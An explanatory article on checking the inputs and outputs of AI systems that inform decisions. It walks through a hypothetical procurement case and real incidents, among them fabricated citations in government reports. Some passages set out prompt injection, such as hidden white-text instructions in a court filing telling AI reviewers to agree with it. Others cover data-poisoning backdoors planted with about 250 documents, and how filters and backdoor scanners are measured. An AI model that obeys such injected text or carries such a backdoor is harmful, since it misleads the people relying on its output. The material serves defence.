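# Output validation and input validation for AI systems whose outputs drive decisions

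## What does it mean to validate an AI system's input or its output?

When an AI system informs a decision, validating its input or output means checking it against some requirement before anyone relies on it. Input validation checks what the system receives, such as training data, prompts, retrieved documents and sensor or database records, before the model uses it. Output validation checks what the model produces before a person or another system acts on it. Software engineers have practised input validation for decades, but output validation for AI is newer, and practitioners still disagree about what counts as an error.

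### From data to decision

Suppose an official at a public purchasing agency asks a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and responds to requests with text) whether to suspend a supplier. Seven stages lie between the model's raw material and the effect on the supplier.

| Stage | In the supplier case | Validation at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text from which a developer built the model, months or years earlier | Input validation, by the developer |
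| Prompt and retrieved documents | The official's question, plus the contracts, inspection reports and register entries that a search tool adds to it | Input validation, by the agency |
| Model | The computation that turns all this into an answer | Neither kind |
| Output | A written briefing with citations | The object of output validation |
| Check | Any test of the briefing before the official relies on it | Output validation |
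| Decision | Suspend the supplier or keep it | Too late for both |
| Consequence | A lost contract, a shortage, or nothing at all | Too late for both |

Different people control the two places where input can be validated. The agency can check the documents that its own search tool retrieves, but it usually has no access to the training data and has to trust that the developer was careful with it.

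Some systems repeat these stages many times. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, in a loop, so that each result feeds the next round. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on the blog Schneier on Security, describes the loop with a scheme that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots: observe, orient, decide, act. Faults can enter at every step. An attacker can corrupt what the agent observes by prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction its operator did not give. Data poisoning, which means planting material in training data or reference sources so that a model later gives wrong outputs, can distort the orientation long before anyone uses the system. Bad training can skew the decision, and the agent can choose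 the wrong tool when it acts. Schneier and Raghavan point out that each tool call relies on the earlier stages without checking them.

In such a loop, whether a text counts as input or output also depends on which model is being considered. The briefing is an output of the model that wrote it and an input to the model that reads it next. If nobody catches an error in the first model's output, the next model receives that error as part of its input data.

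### Why conventional software checks its inputs

Mozilla's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, defines the practice as checking that the input a website accepts is what its developers expect. Syntactic validation checks the input's form, such as whether a number field holds a number. Semantic validation checks its content, such as whether the number is within the permitted range. In the supplier case, a syntactic test would confirm that a supplier number has the right number of digits, and a semantic test would confirm that it belongs to a firm in the register.

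Conventional software mostly checked inputs because its developers trusted the program but not the user. They had written the code and tested it before release, and could expect it to behave the same way each time. Google's *SAIF risk map components*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework, describes traditional software as static code that fixes the logic and is triggered by user inputs. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a shop whose program multiplies a price of 20.00, which the customer cannot change, by whatever quantity the customer enters. A customer who orders minus five items gets a total of minus 100, and the shop pays the customer. Requiring a positive quantity prevents this, and any valid quantity then gives a correct total because the program always performs the same multiplication.

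(Even in conventional software a valid input could cause trouble further in. MITRE's example is the surname O'Reilly, which passes any sensible test for names and whose apostrophe can still break a database query.)

A language model breaks the assumption that the program is reliable. Its developers choose the training data and method, but nobody writes down the rule by which the model turns an inspection report into a sentence about a supplier, so nobody can read that rule or test it in isolation. Program and data are also less separate. In the shop example, a customer's entry can change the quantity but never the formula. A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, describes it as a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two. Input validation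 is still useful, and Google lists it among the controls it recommends for models, but it can no longer establish whether the result is right.

### What counts as a wrong output

The best-known fault in model output is hallucination, in which a model presents something false or unsupported as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an openly available model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

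"False" and "unsupported" are different faults, though, and an output can have one without the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

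Liu and colleagues conclude that nobody should call an output a hallucination before settling three things: which reference decides what is true, how much of that reference the model could see, and which source prevails when sources conflict. The reference might be a document, the real world or the current state of a web page. An output is then a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false according to the reference. The agency would need a rule for conflicts. If the official register and the supplier's letter disagree about a safety certificate, somebody has to decide which prevails before anyone can check the briefing.

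Decisions also rest on outputs that are not claims of fact. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act, divide outputs into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, according to the level of human involvement. Sorting outputs by what would show them to be wrong is more useful for checking them, and gives a slightly different set of four categories: factual claims, scores or classifications, recommendations or forecasts, and actions by an agent.

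A factual claim, such as "the supplier's safety certificate has lapsed", is wrong if the chosen reference contradicts it. Dates matter because a claim that was true of the register in March can be false by June.

A classification is wrong if the thing belongs to a different class. C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College, in *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), uses the example of a system that identifies enemy vehicles. The operator may be unsure at the time, but somebody can in principle establish what the vehicle was and retrain the model if the classification was wrong. A single numerical score is harder to check. If a model gives a supplier a 70 per cent chance of delivering late and the delivery arrives on time, the score may still have been good. An evaluator has to look at many suppliers with that score and check whether about 70 in every 100 deliver late.

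Decision-makers must act before they can know whether a forecast is right, and they may never learn whether a recommendation was. Pfaff notes that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. In the supplier case, if the agency suspends the firm, nobody will ever learn whether it would have delivered. Before the decision, a reviewer can examine the recommendation's basis, which consists of the facts it uses, the step from those facts to the advice, and the alternatives it leaves out. At that stage, calling a recommendation wrong is useful only if it means that this basis does not support it.

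Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent's action can go wrong. In their example, a user tells an agent to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". An agent that tries to click a "Submit" button is hallucinating, because it has a false belief about the page. An agent that reads the page correctly but presses "Cancel" to pay has made a bad plan. An agent that reads the page correctly but ignores the request has failed to follow its instruction. All three leave the bill unpaid, but a check that compares the agent's beliefs with the page would find only the first.

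The European Commission points out that a recommendation becomes a decision when a system applies it automatically. If the agency connects the model to its contract software, the output "suspend this supplier" becomes a command rather than advice, even though the text is the same. The agency can then validate the output only in the time before the software executes it.

### Measuring a check

A check's detection rate is the share of wrong outputs it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags. Judging a check requires both numbers. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls a guard (a check on outputs before use) "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output and "permissive" if it passes every permitted one. A guard can therefore be perfectly sound by blocking everything, or perfectly permissive by passing everything.

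Both rates depend, sometimes very strongly, on what the tester means by "wrong". Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected 900 answers by three small language models to questions from public test sets, and a human annotator marked each answer as factually right or wrong. They then gave the answers to several judge models, language models that assess another model's output. The annotator marked 134 of Llama-3-8B's 300 answers as wrong and 166 as right. The judge in the table below is GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced.

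| What the judge had to flag | Wrong answers flagged (of 134) | Right answers flagged (of 166) | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything the short reference answer did not support | 133 | 110 | 99% | 66% |
| Only contradictions and false specific claims | 121 | 20 | 90% | 12% |

The judge and the answers were the same in both rows. Under the first criterion, an answer such as "Paris, on the Seine" fails if the reference contains only "Paris", even though the addition is true. A more capable judge does not remove the problem, since GPT-5.4 was among the strongest models tested and had the most false alarms of this sort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, given the same first instruction, had a detection rate of 88 per cent with 16 per cent false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues do not know why the two models differed so much. Human marking is also imperfect. When a second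 annotator independently marked 300 of the 900 answers, agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Even when a judge has good rates, the share of its flags that are correct depends on how common errors are. In the second row, 121 of the 141 flagged answers (86 per cent) were wrong, but nearly half of all the answers were wrong. If a better model gave only 50 wrong answers in every 1,000, and the judge still flagged 90 per cent of wrong answers and 12 per cent of right ones, it would flag 45 wrong answers and 114 right ones. Fewer than three flags in ten would point to a real error, and the judge would still miss five wrong answers.

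### Three output checks and a test case

A cross-model consistency check compares outputs or judgements from two or more models and treats disagreement as a warning. Source verification checks whether a cited source exists, is relevant, supports the claim and is trustworthy. In a red-team review, a person or model attacks an output before anyone uses it. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a guide for researchers, recommends an everyday version of each: putting the question to a second model, going back to the original paper, and asking in a fresh session what a sceptical reviewer would say. Tests run by ordinary software and review by the person making the decision can be used alongside these checks.

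How much checking an output needs depends on the consequences of an error. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University (UNU), in *The "Doubt and Cross-Validate" Protocol* (2026), wants anyone who relies on AI to ask which decision it influences, whom that decision affects and what happens when the system fails. Suppose the purchasing official is deciding whether to suspend a firm that sells surgical gloves to public hospitals. If the official suspends it needlessly, the firm loses its contract and the hospitals may run short of gloves. If the official wrongly lets it continue, the hospitals may be left with gloves that tear.

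The model returns two pages that recommend suspension, with a citation for every factual statement. Most of the briefing is accurate. Four passages in this imaginary document are not sound:

- The briefing cites a government audit of the supplier's factory, complete with title, date and reference number. No such audit exists.
- It cites a real inspection report as evidence that the supplier's quality control had collapsed. The inspectors had in fact rejected two batches out of forty and accepted the replacements.
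- It gives the supplier's safety certificate as lapsed, and the register entry in the agency's files agrees. The supplier renewed the certificate two months after the agency saved that entry.
- It predicts that the supplier will fail to meet next year's contract, on the strength of three late deliveries out of sixty. The three deliveries really were late, and the citation for them is correct.

The first three resemble faults that MIDAS warns researchers about: invented citations, summaries that overstate how conclusive the evidence is, and outdated requirements. The guide explains that a careful reader can miss them because an invented citation looks exactly like a real one, and a summary that distorts a study still reads like competent work.

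## What do input checks catch, and where do they stop?

One of the four faults in the supplier briefing, the outdated certificate entry, was already in the agency's files when the model wrote the briefing. A reviewer who compares the briefing with those files will find that they agree, and will become more confident in a false statement.

Stale records are the best argument for checking inputs. Once a model has turned a stale record into a sentence, the sentence doesn't show the record's age, and it will pass any output check that uses the same record as its reference. Before the model runs, ordinary software can catch the problem by comparing the record's date with today's, which takes almost no computation. Correcting the record also corrects every later answer that draws on it, whereas an output reviewer would have to catch the error again in each new briefing.

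### Checks on records

Format and range tests would pass the outdated certificate entry, because an old expiry date is still a valid date. Catching it requires a freshness test, which checks when somebody last confirmed the record. The agency could, for example, block the model from using any certificate entry more than 30 days old until the agency's software has looked the certificate up again in the live register. A provenance test checks where the record came from and whether anyone has altered it since.

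Another kind of check looks for data unlike anything in the model's training. Suppose the agency also has a system that grades photographs of gloves, which its developer trained only on white latex gloves. Given a photograph of a blue nitrile glove, the system will still return a grade, because it has no other possible output. A detector for unfamiliar data measures how far the new photograph is from the training photographs and raises a warning above some threshold. If the threshold is too low, photographs from every new camera will trigger warnings, and if it is too high, the detector will miss the blue gloves. No threshold would help with the certificate, because a stale entry looks like thousands of correct ones.

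### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises a Bloomberg account of an internal Pentagon investigation, which put the number of children killed at 123. A UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total death toll at more than 150. According to the Bloomberg account, investigators found that faulty intelligence, dated imagery and heavy dependence on AI all contributed.

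The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings in 2018. A US analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database planners used to develop targets. Later reviews of the building did not lead anyone to update that database either.

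Planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite imagery, surveillance and other intelligence. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the data Maven uses or for finding errors in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. Officials also named causes unrelated to software, including cuts in civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming assault, which left less time to check the more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours.

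The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation on 26 November 2026, according to Newsweek. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed its own intelligence review. The public's knowledge of the inquiry therefore comes from officials speaking to reporters.

If their account is right, the record would have passed a format test. It might also have passed a freshness test, if the later reviews had reset its date. Catching the error would have required comparing databases, for example with a rule that holds back any target if another system contains a later, conflicting note. After the strike, Palantir reportedly built similar tools, which re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. According to the accounts, some staff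 also expected the software to check the data, while the vendor considered the data someone else's responsibility.

### Text that carries instructions

The agency's search tool retrieves letters from the supplier as well as official records. Suppose one of those letters contains an instruction for any AI system that reads it to recommend renewal. This is a prompt injection, and at first sight it resembles SQL injection, an old problem in conventional software. SQL is the standard language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name, and the database executes it.

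Developers can prevent SQL injection by using parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model receives the operator's request and the supplier's letter as one text, with no separate channel for data. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, therefore concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, the way they can prevent SQL injection.

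Screening for injections makes a successful attack less likely but can't rule one out. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Marking outside text as data makes an attack harder, though Schneier on Security notes that attackers can include the same markers in their own text. David C puts more weight on limiting the damage, through ordinary software that restricts what the system can do and a rule that a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under such a rule, a model reading a supplier's letter could not change the supplier's contract.

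In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, hid such instructions in court filings. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, he used white three-point type and told any AI model that might review the document to agree with the filing. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, report that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reading the docket on paper. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the instructions did not affect any ruling. Elliott said he was auditing the court's systems. After the court warned him, he kept hiding text, though by then it was jokes rather than instructions, and on 6 August the judge withdrew his right to file electronically.

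Connecticut's court rules already require people who use AI to verify what it produces. In an order quoted in Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026), the judge observed that a framework for catching unreliable output does not reach a person who manipulates the input. This is plainly right about the rules, since the duty falls on the tool's user and Elliott was trying to influence someone else's tool. But it goes a little too far as a claim about technique, because a judge who read both the motion and an AI summary of it could still notice that the summary was suspiciously favourable.

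The hidden text was easy to find. The law firm Alston & Bird recommends copying a PDF's text into a plain text editor, where white type becomes visible. Software could do the same for every filing by comparing the words on the displayed page with the words in the file. Schlegel, in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, had already raised the worry that a court's software may take in one document while the judge reads another. Comparing the two catches a hidden instruction however the attacker words it, but misses an instruction in ordinary black type.

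Models can sometimes do the screening themselves. Alston & Bird report that in a similar Brazilian case, the court's own AI tool caught the hidden text. The court fined the two lawyers responsible, according to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026). When 404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT, it ruled against the motion and, when asked, said it had noticed the instruction and ignored it. That is one trial of a crude injection, and a model's later account of what influenced it is weak evidence.

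### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning happens much earlier, when a developer gathers text for training. Much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Attackers often aim to create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). In the main comparison, they trained each model on an amount of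 text proportional to its size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They then tested each model on 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's text by more than 50.

With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably on any model. With 250, it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team trained finished models further. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little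 difference to the attack.

The result is limited because gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and anyone who triggered it would notice at once. Anthropic says in its summary that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect computer code or safety behaviour, and that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, which taught a model to switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic thinks has always been the main obstacle.

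Still, if the number of poisoned documents matters, a filter's percentage score can be misleading. If a filter has to leave no more than 100 poisoned documents, a limit based on the thresholds from the gibberish experiment, it must remove at least 60 per cent when an attacker plants 250 and at least 99 per cent when the attacker plants 10,000.

Measurements on other kinds of data show the same difficulty. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) tested a filter for a system that recognises spoken commands. In most cases the filter removed over 98 per cent of the poisoned recordings, and it never removed more than 8 per cent of the good ones. Yet a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to make the attack's success rate rise sharply. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested a filter for models that learn from images and text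 together by measuring how the model behaved after training on the filtered data. The attack's success rate fell to 1 per cent or less in 13 of 19 set-ups and to 10 per cent or less in 17, but was still above 10 per cent in the other two.

### What an operator can inspect

Filtering training data is a job for the model's developer, not the agency purchasing it. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts defences against poisoning by when they apply, which determines the access they need. Removing suspicious samples requires the training data, limiting their effect during training requires control of the training run, and examining a finished model requires its weights (the values of its parameters) and a small set of clean examples. An agency that downloads an open-weight model can attempt the last of these, but one that uses a model through a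 provider's online service can do none of them.

Scanners for downloaded models have become fairly good at finding simple backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and none of 13 clean models. But with only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and the scanner is not guaranteed to catch triggers that vary with context.

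The Microsoft scanner samples text from the suspect model in case the model has memorised its trigger and reproduces it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this sampling step alone on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples was related to it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for traces of the trigger in the weights, without running the model. It correctly named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, and in 10 of 12 where the attacker had retrained part of the model to camouflage the backdoor. Both models in the main test were tiny by current standards.

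Asking the model test questions is a poor substitute for either method. Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. An agency that relies on an online service can inspect its own prompts, records and retrieved documents, and ask the provider where the training data came from. Even armed forces depend on outside data. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), by the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti, lists secure data supply chains and dataset validation among the defences, but calls the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets.

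### Filters before the model, after it, or both

A provider can also place filters around a finished model, and Anthropic has published measurements of how placement affects them. Its Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to recognise content forbidden by a written set of rules, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They do not check whether an answer is true, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how well a filter would catch factual errors.

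Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, compared several arrangements of safeguards on a sample of prompts from people Anthropic had invited to attack the system. With safety training alone, about 14 per cent of the attempts produced a harmful answer. An input filter reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding an output filter reduced it to 0.5 per cent. These figures do not show how well the output filter would have worked alone. The prototype was also impractical because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. An improved pair of filters, tested on a different set of attacks, cut the success rate from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent.

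In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then compared separate filters with a single filter that reads the output together with its input. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Arrangement | Serious failures found | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Filtering cost (first row = 100) |
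|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads input and output together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| The same, after a cheaper first filter | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| The same, after a first filter that reads the model's internal activity | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The failure rates suggest that reading input and output together works better, but the counts are very small. At the first system's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four failures on average, and two or fewer would occur by chance roughly one time in five. The combined filter also used a larger model to judge outputs than the older output filter did, so model size may explain part of the improvement.

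The savings are much clearer. In the last arrangement, a first filter that needs very little computing power checks every exchange and passes about 5.5 per cent of them to a filter that needs much more. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, cites an Anthropic estimate that the newer system adds roughly 1 per cent to computing costs. The purchasing agency could not build this first filter for a model it reaches through an online service, because the filter needs access to the model's internal computations.

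Cunningham and colleagues combined the two filters because an output can look harmless on its own but be harmful when read with the request that produced it. Similarly, the supplier briefing's claim that the firm's quality control had collapsed looks unremarkable until a reviewer compares it with the inspection report cited for it.

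## How do bad outputs reach decisions when the inputs were sound?

The inspection report in the supplier case was genuine, current and about the right factory, so it would have passed any input check. But the model described two rejected batches out of forty as a collapse of quality control. The agency could get this kind of error even if its files were in perfect order.

### Why a sound input is not enough

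An input check can only establish facts about the input, for example that a record is recent or that a letter contains no hidden instructions. The output also depends on the model, and often on chance, because a language model usually picks each word at random from several candidates, favouring the likelier ones. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for the same birthday three times, it gave three different dates. At least two of the dates had to be wrong, but the question was the same each time, so checking it could not have distinguished a right answer from a wrong one.

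Even when its input is sound, a model can invent something, like the government audit in the supplier briefing, or misread a genuine document, like the inspection report. It can also omit something that matters. A briefing could mention the supplier's three late deliveries, leave out the fifty-seven punctual ones, and still contain no false sentences. An agent can also act beyond its task, for instance by suspending the supplier when the official only wanted advice.

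Output checks can also catch some faults that began in the input, even if nobody knows the cause. Suppose a reviewer calls the body that issued the supplier's safety certificate and learns that the certificate is valid. The reviewer then knows that the briefing's statement is false, whether the agency's entry was out of date, somebody had tampered with the entry, or the model had misread the date. This works only if the reviewer uses a source other than the records the model used.

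A perfect input check would still let through the errors that the model itself makes, and only a check after the model has run can find those. This does not mean that output checks are reliable, or that they are worth running on every output.

### A correct link and a false citation

One clear example comes from a copyright lawsuit that several music publishers brought against Anthropic. Olivia Chen, an Anthropic employee, cited an article from the journal The American Statistician in her expert testimony. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic is forced to apologize after Claude undercuts its legal team*, Anthropic's lawyers gave Claude the correct link to the article and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude got the journal, year and link right but made up the title and authors.

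The citation went into Chen's testimony. A manual review missed its two errors, along with other mistakes that Claude had introduced into the citations. The publishers' lawyers noticed, the judge demanded an explanation, and Anthropic's attorney had to apologise. The company pointed out that the article exists and supports what Chen said. Comparing the citation with the article's first page would have revealed both errors.

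The lawyers' request was accurate, so somebody checking it for mistakes would have found none. But it gave Claude a link instead of the article itself. It is unclear whether Claude opened the link, and if it didn't, it had to guess the title and authors. Giving it the first page would probably have helped. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) similarly recommends setting up AI research assistants to cite sources they have retrieved instead of citing from memory, which should make invented citations rarer.

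### Invented sources in three government documents

Three official documents from 2025 and 2026 had the same kind of fault on a larger scale. The public accounts do not include the drafters' prompts, so we do not know what anyone asked a model to do.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes an annual survey of cyber threats. According to ENISA's *Cyber Threats*, the survey's many footnotes are meant to validate its findings. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, grew suspicious of two ENISA reports from October and November 2025 because many passages struck them as inconclusive. When they clicked on the links to the cited sources, many did not work. In one of the reports, 26 of 492 footnotes were incorrect, according to a count by the magazine Der Spiegel cited in heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*.

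The researchers found strong signs that an AI model had invented the sources. A dead link alone is weak evidence of this, since websites often move their pages, but it is a good reason to look further. Software could have opened all 492 links before publication and given a person a short list to investigate. ENISA later issued a revised version that, according to George, corrected some of the links. The accounts do not name any decision that was based on the faulty footnotes.

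South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026. On 25 April, the news site News24 reported that the draft cited made-up research (the investigation is listed in the references of *Call for comments on and withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft the next day. An internal inquiry had by then confirmed the finding, according to WeeTracker's *AI-Generated Fake Citations In South Africa’s AI Policy Serve Major Blunder* (2026).

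Counts of the fictitious references differ slightly. George gives at least six of 67 academic citations, or 9 per cent, while the law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives at least 10 per cent, which would mean at least seven. Malatsi said the "most plausible explanation" was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. In the statement, which another law firm, Fasken (2026), reproduces, he promised consequences for those responsible for quality assurance as well as for drafting, so the department evidently had people whose job was to check the document. Searching a library catalogue for 67 titles would have taken them a few hours at most. Instead, the comment period served as the output check, and the draft never became policy.

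The US document, an assessment of children's health, was published in May 2025 by the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) Commission, which the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., leads. Reporters at the news outlet NOTUS spent five days going through its 522 citations, according to Gizmodo. *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025), Undark's republication of the NOTUS investigation, reports that seven of the sources did not appear to exist. One was a study of anxiety in adolescents. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as its first author, told the reporters she had not written it.

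The evidence that a model was involved is stronger here than for the other two documents. George notes that The Washington Post found the marker "oaicite", which OpenAI's tools leave in citations they generate, in dozens of the assessment's footnotes. Searching the file for that word would have alerted an editor before publication, but it would have missed the real sources that did not support the claims attached to them. The assessment cited a review by the biostatistician Joanne McKenzie and her team as evidence that therapy alone works better than medication for mental health, an error that only someone who opened the review could have caught. "We did not include psychotherapy in our review," McKenzie told NOTUS, as quoted by The Daily Beast.

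Government spokespeople described the faults as minor citation and formatting errors and told NOTUS that the substance of the assessment was unchanged. However, Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that the updated version replaced the false citations with sources that backed its findings but also changed how it presented those findings in some places. The commission's strategy for improving children's health followed on 9 September 2025, according to Scientific American's *A 'Make America Healthy Again' Report Goes Easy on the Food Industry*. The assessment was therefore part of the policymaking process, although nobody has traced a particular measure in the strategy to an invented study.

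| Document | Faulty references | Total | Share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two ENISA reports | 26 | 492 footnotes | 5.3% | Incorrect footnotes |
| South African draft AI policy | At least 6 | 67 academic citations | 9.0% | Fabricated sources |
| US children's health assessment | At least 7 | 522 citations | 1.3% | Sources that do not appear to exist |

The percentages are not comparable. The US share would be several times higher if it included the dozens of broken links that the reporters also found.

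Without the prompts, we also can't know whether the inputs were sound. A drafter may have pasted in somebody else's bad bibliography, or asked for "ten studies showing" something that no study shows. These three documents are therefore weaker evidence than the lawyers' citation that a model can produce a bad output from a good input. They are better evidence that output checks work even when the cause of a fault is unknown, since the researchers and reporters found the faults without knowing how anyone had written the documents.

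### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) commissioned Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which enforces the obligations of welfare recipients. According to letters in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* (freedom of information), the department had agreed to the use of AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte disclosed that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and acknowledged that these tools had probably contributed to the errors.

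The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. It cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title. It also contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the problems and alerted the media, according to Newsday. On 22 August a journalist raised the errors with the department, which had already published the report.

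The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 per cent of the contract. A spokesperson told CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000. A catalogue search would have caught the two books, and a text search of the judgment would have caught the quotation.

Deloitte maintains that the corrections do not affect its findings or recommendations. If that is right, the findings never depended on the sources cited for them, and readers could not have tested the findings by checking the footnotes. The complaint about Carney's article also concerned how Deloitte used it. According to the journalist's enquiry, Deloitte cited the article in support of principles for designing software, whereas Carney argues against imposing excessive conditions on welfare recipients. Correcting the title does not address that objection. It is not known whether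 a consultant or a model chose the article.

### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group, a committee that advises on public events, had to consider whether fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match against Aston Villa in the city. On 24 October, West Midlands Police gave the group a written report which stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

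Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the report at the Home Secretary's request. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) says one interviewee told his team that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told MPs "We do not use AI" and said that an officer had "basically Googled" earlier matches. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that Guildford later wrote to the MPs to correct this, saying he had only recently learned of the Copilot search. A force that does not know it is using AI cannot apply a special procedure for checking AI outputs. An ordinary fact-check against a list of Maccabi's past matches would still have caught the error, whatever the source of the claim.

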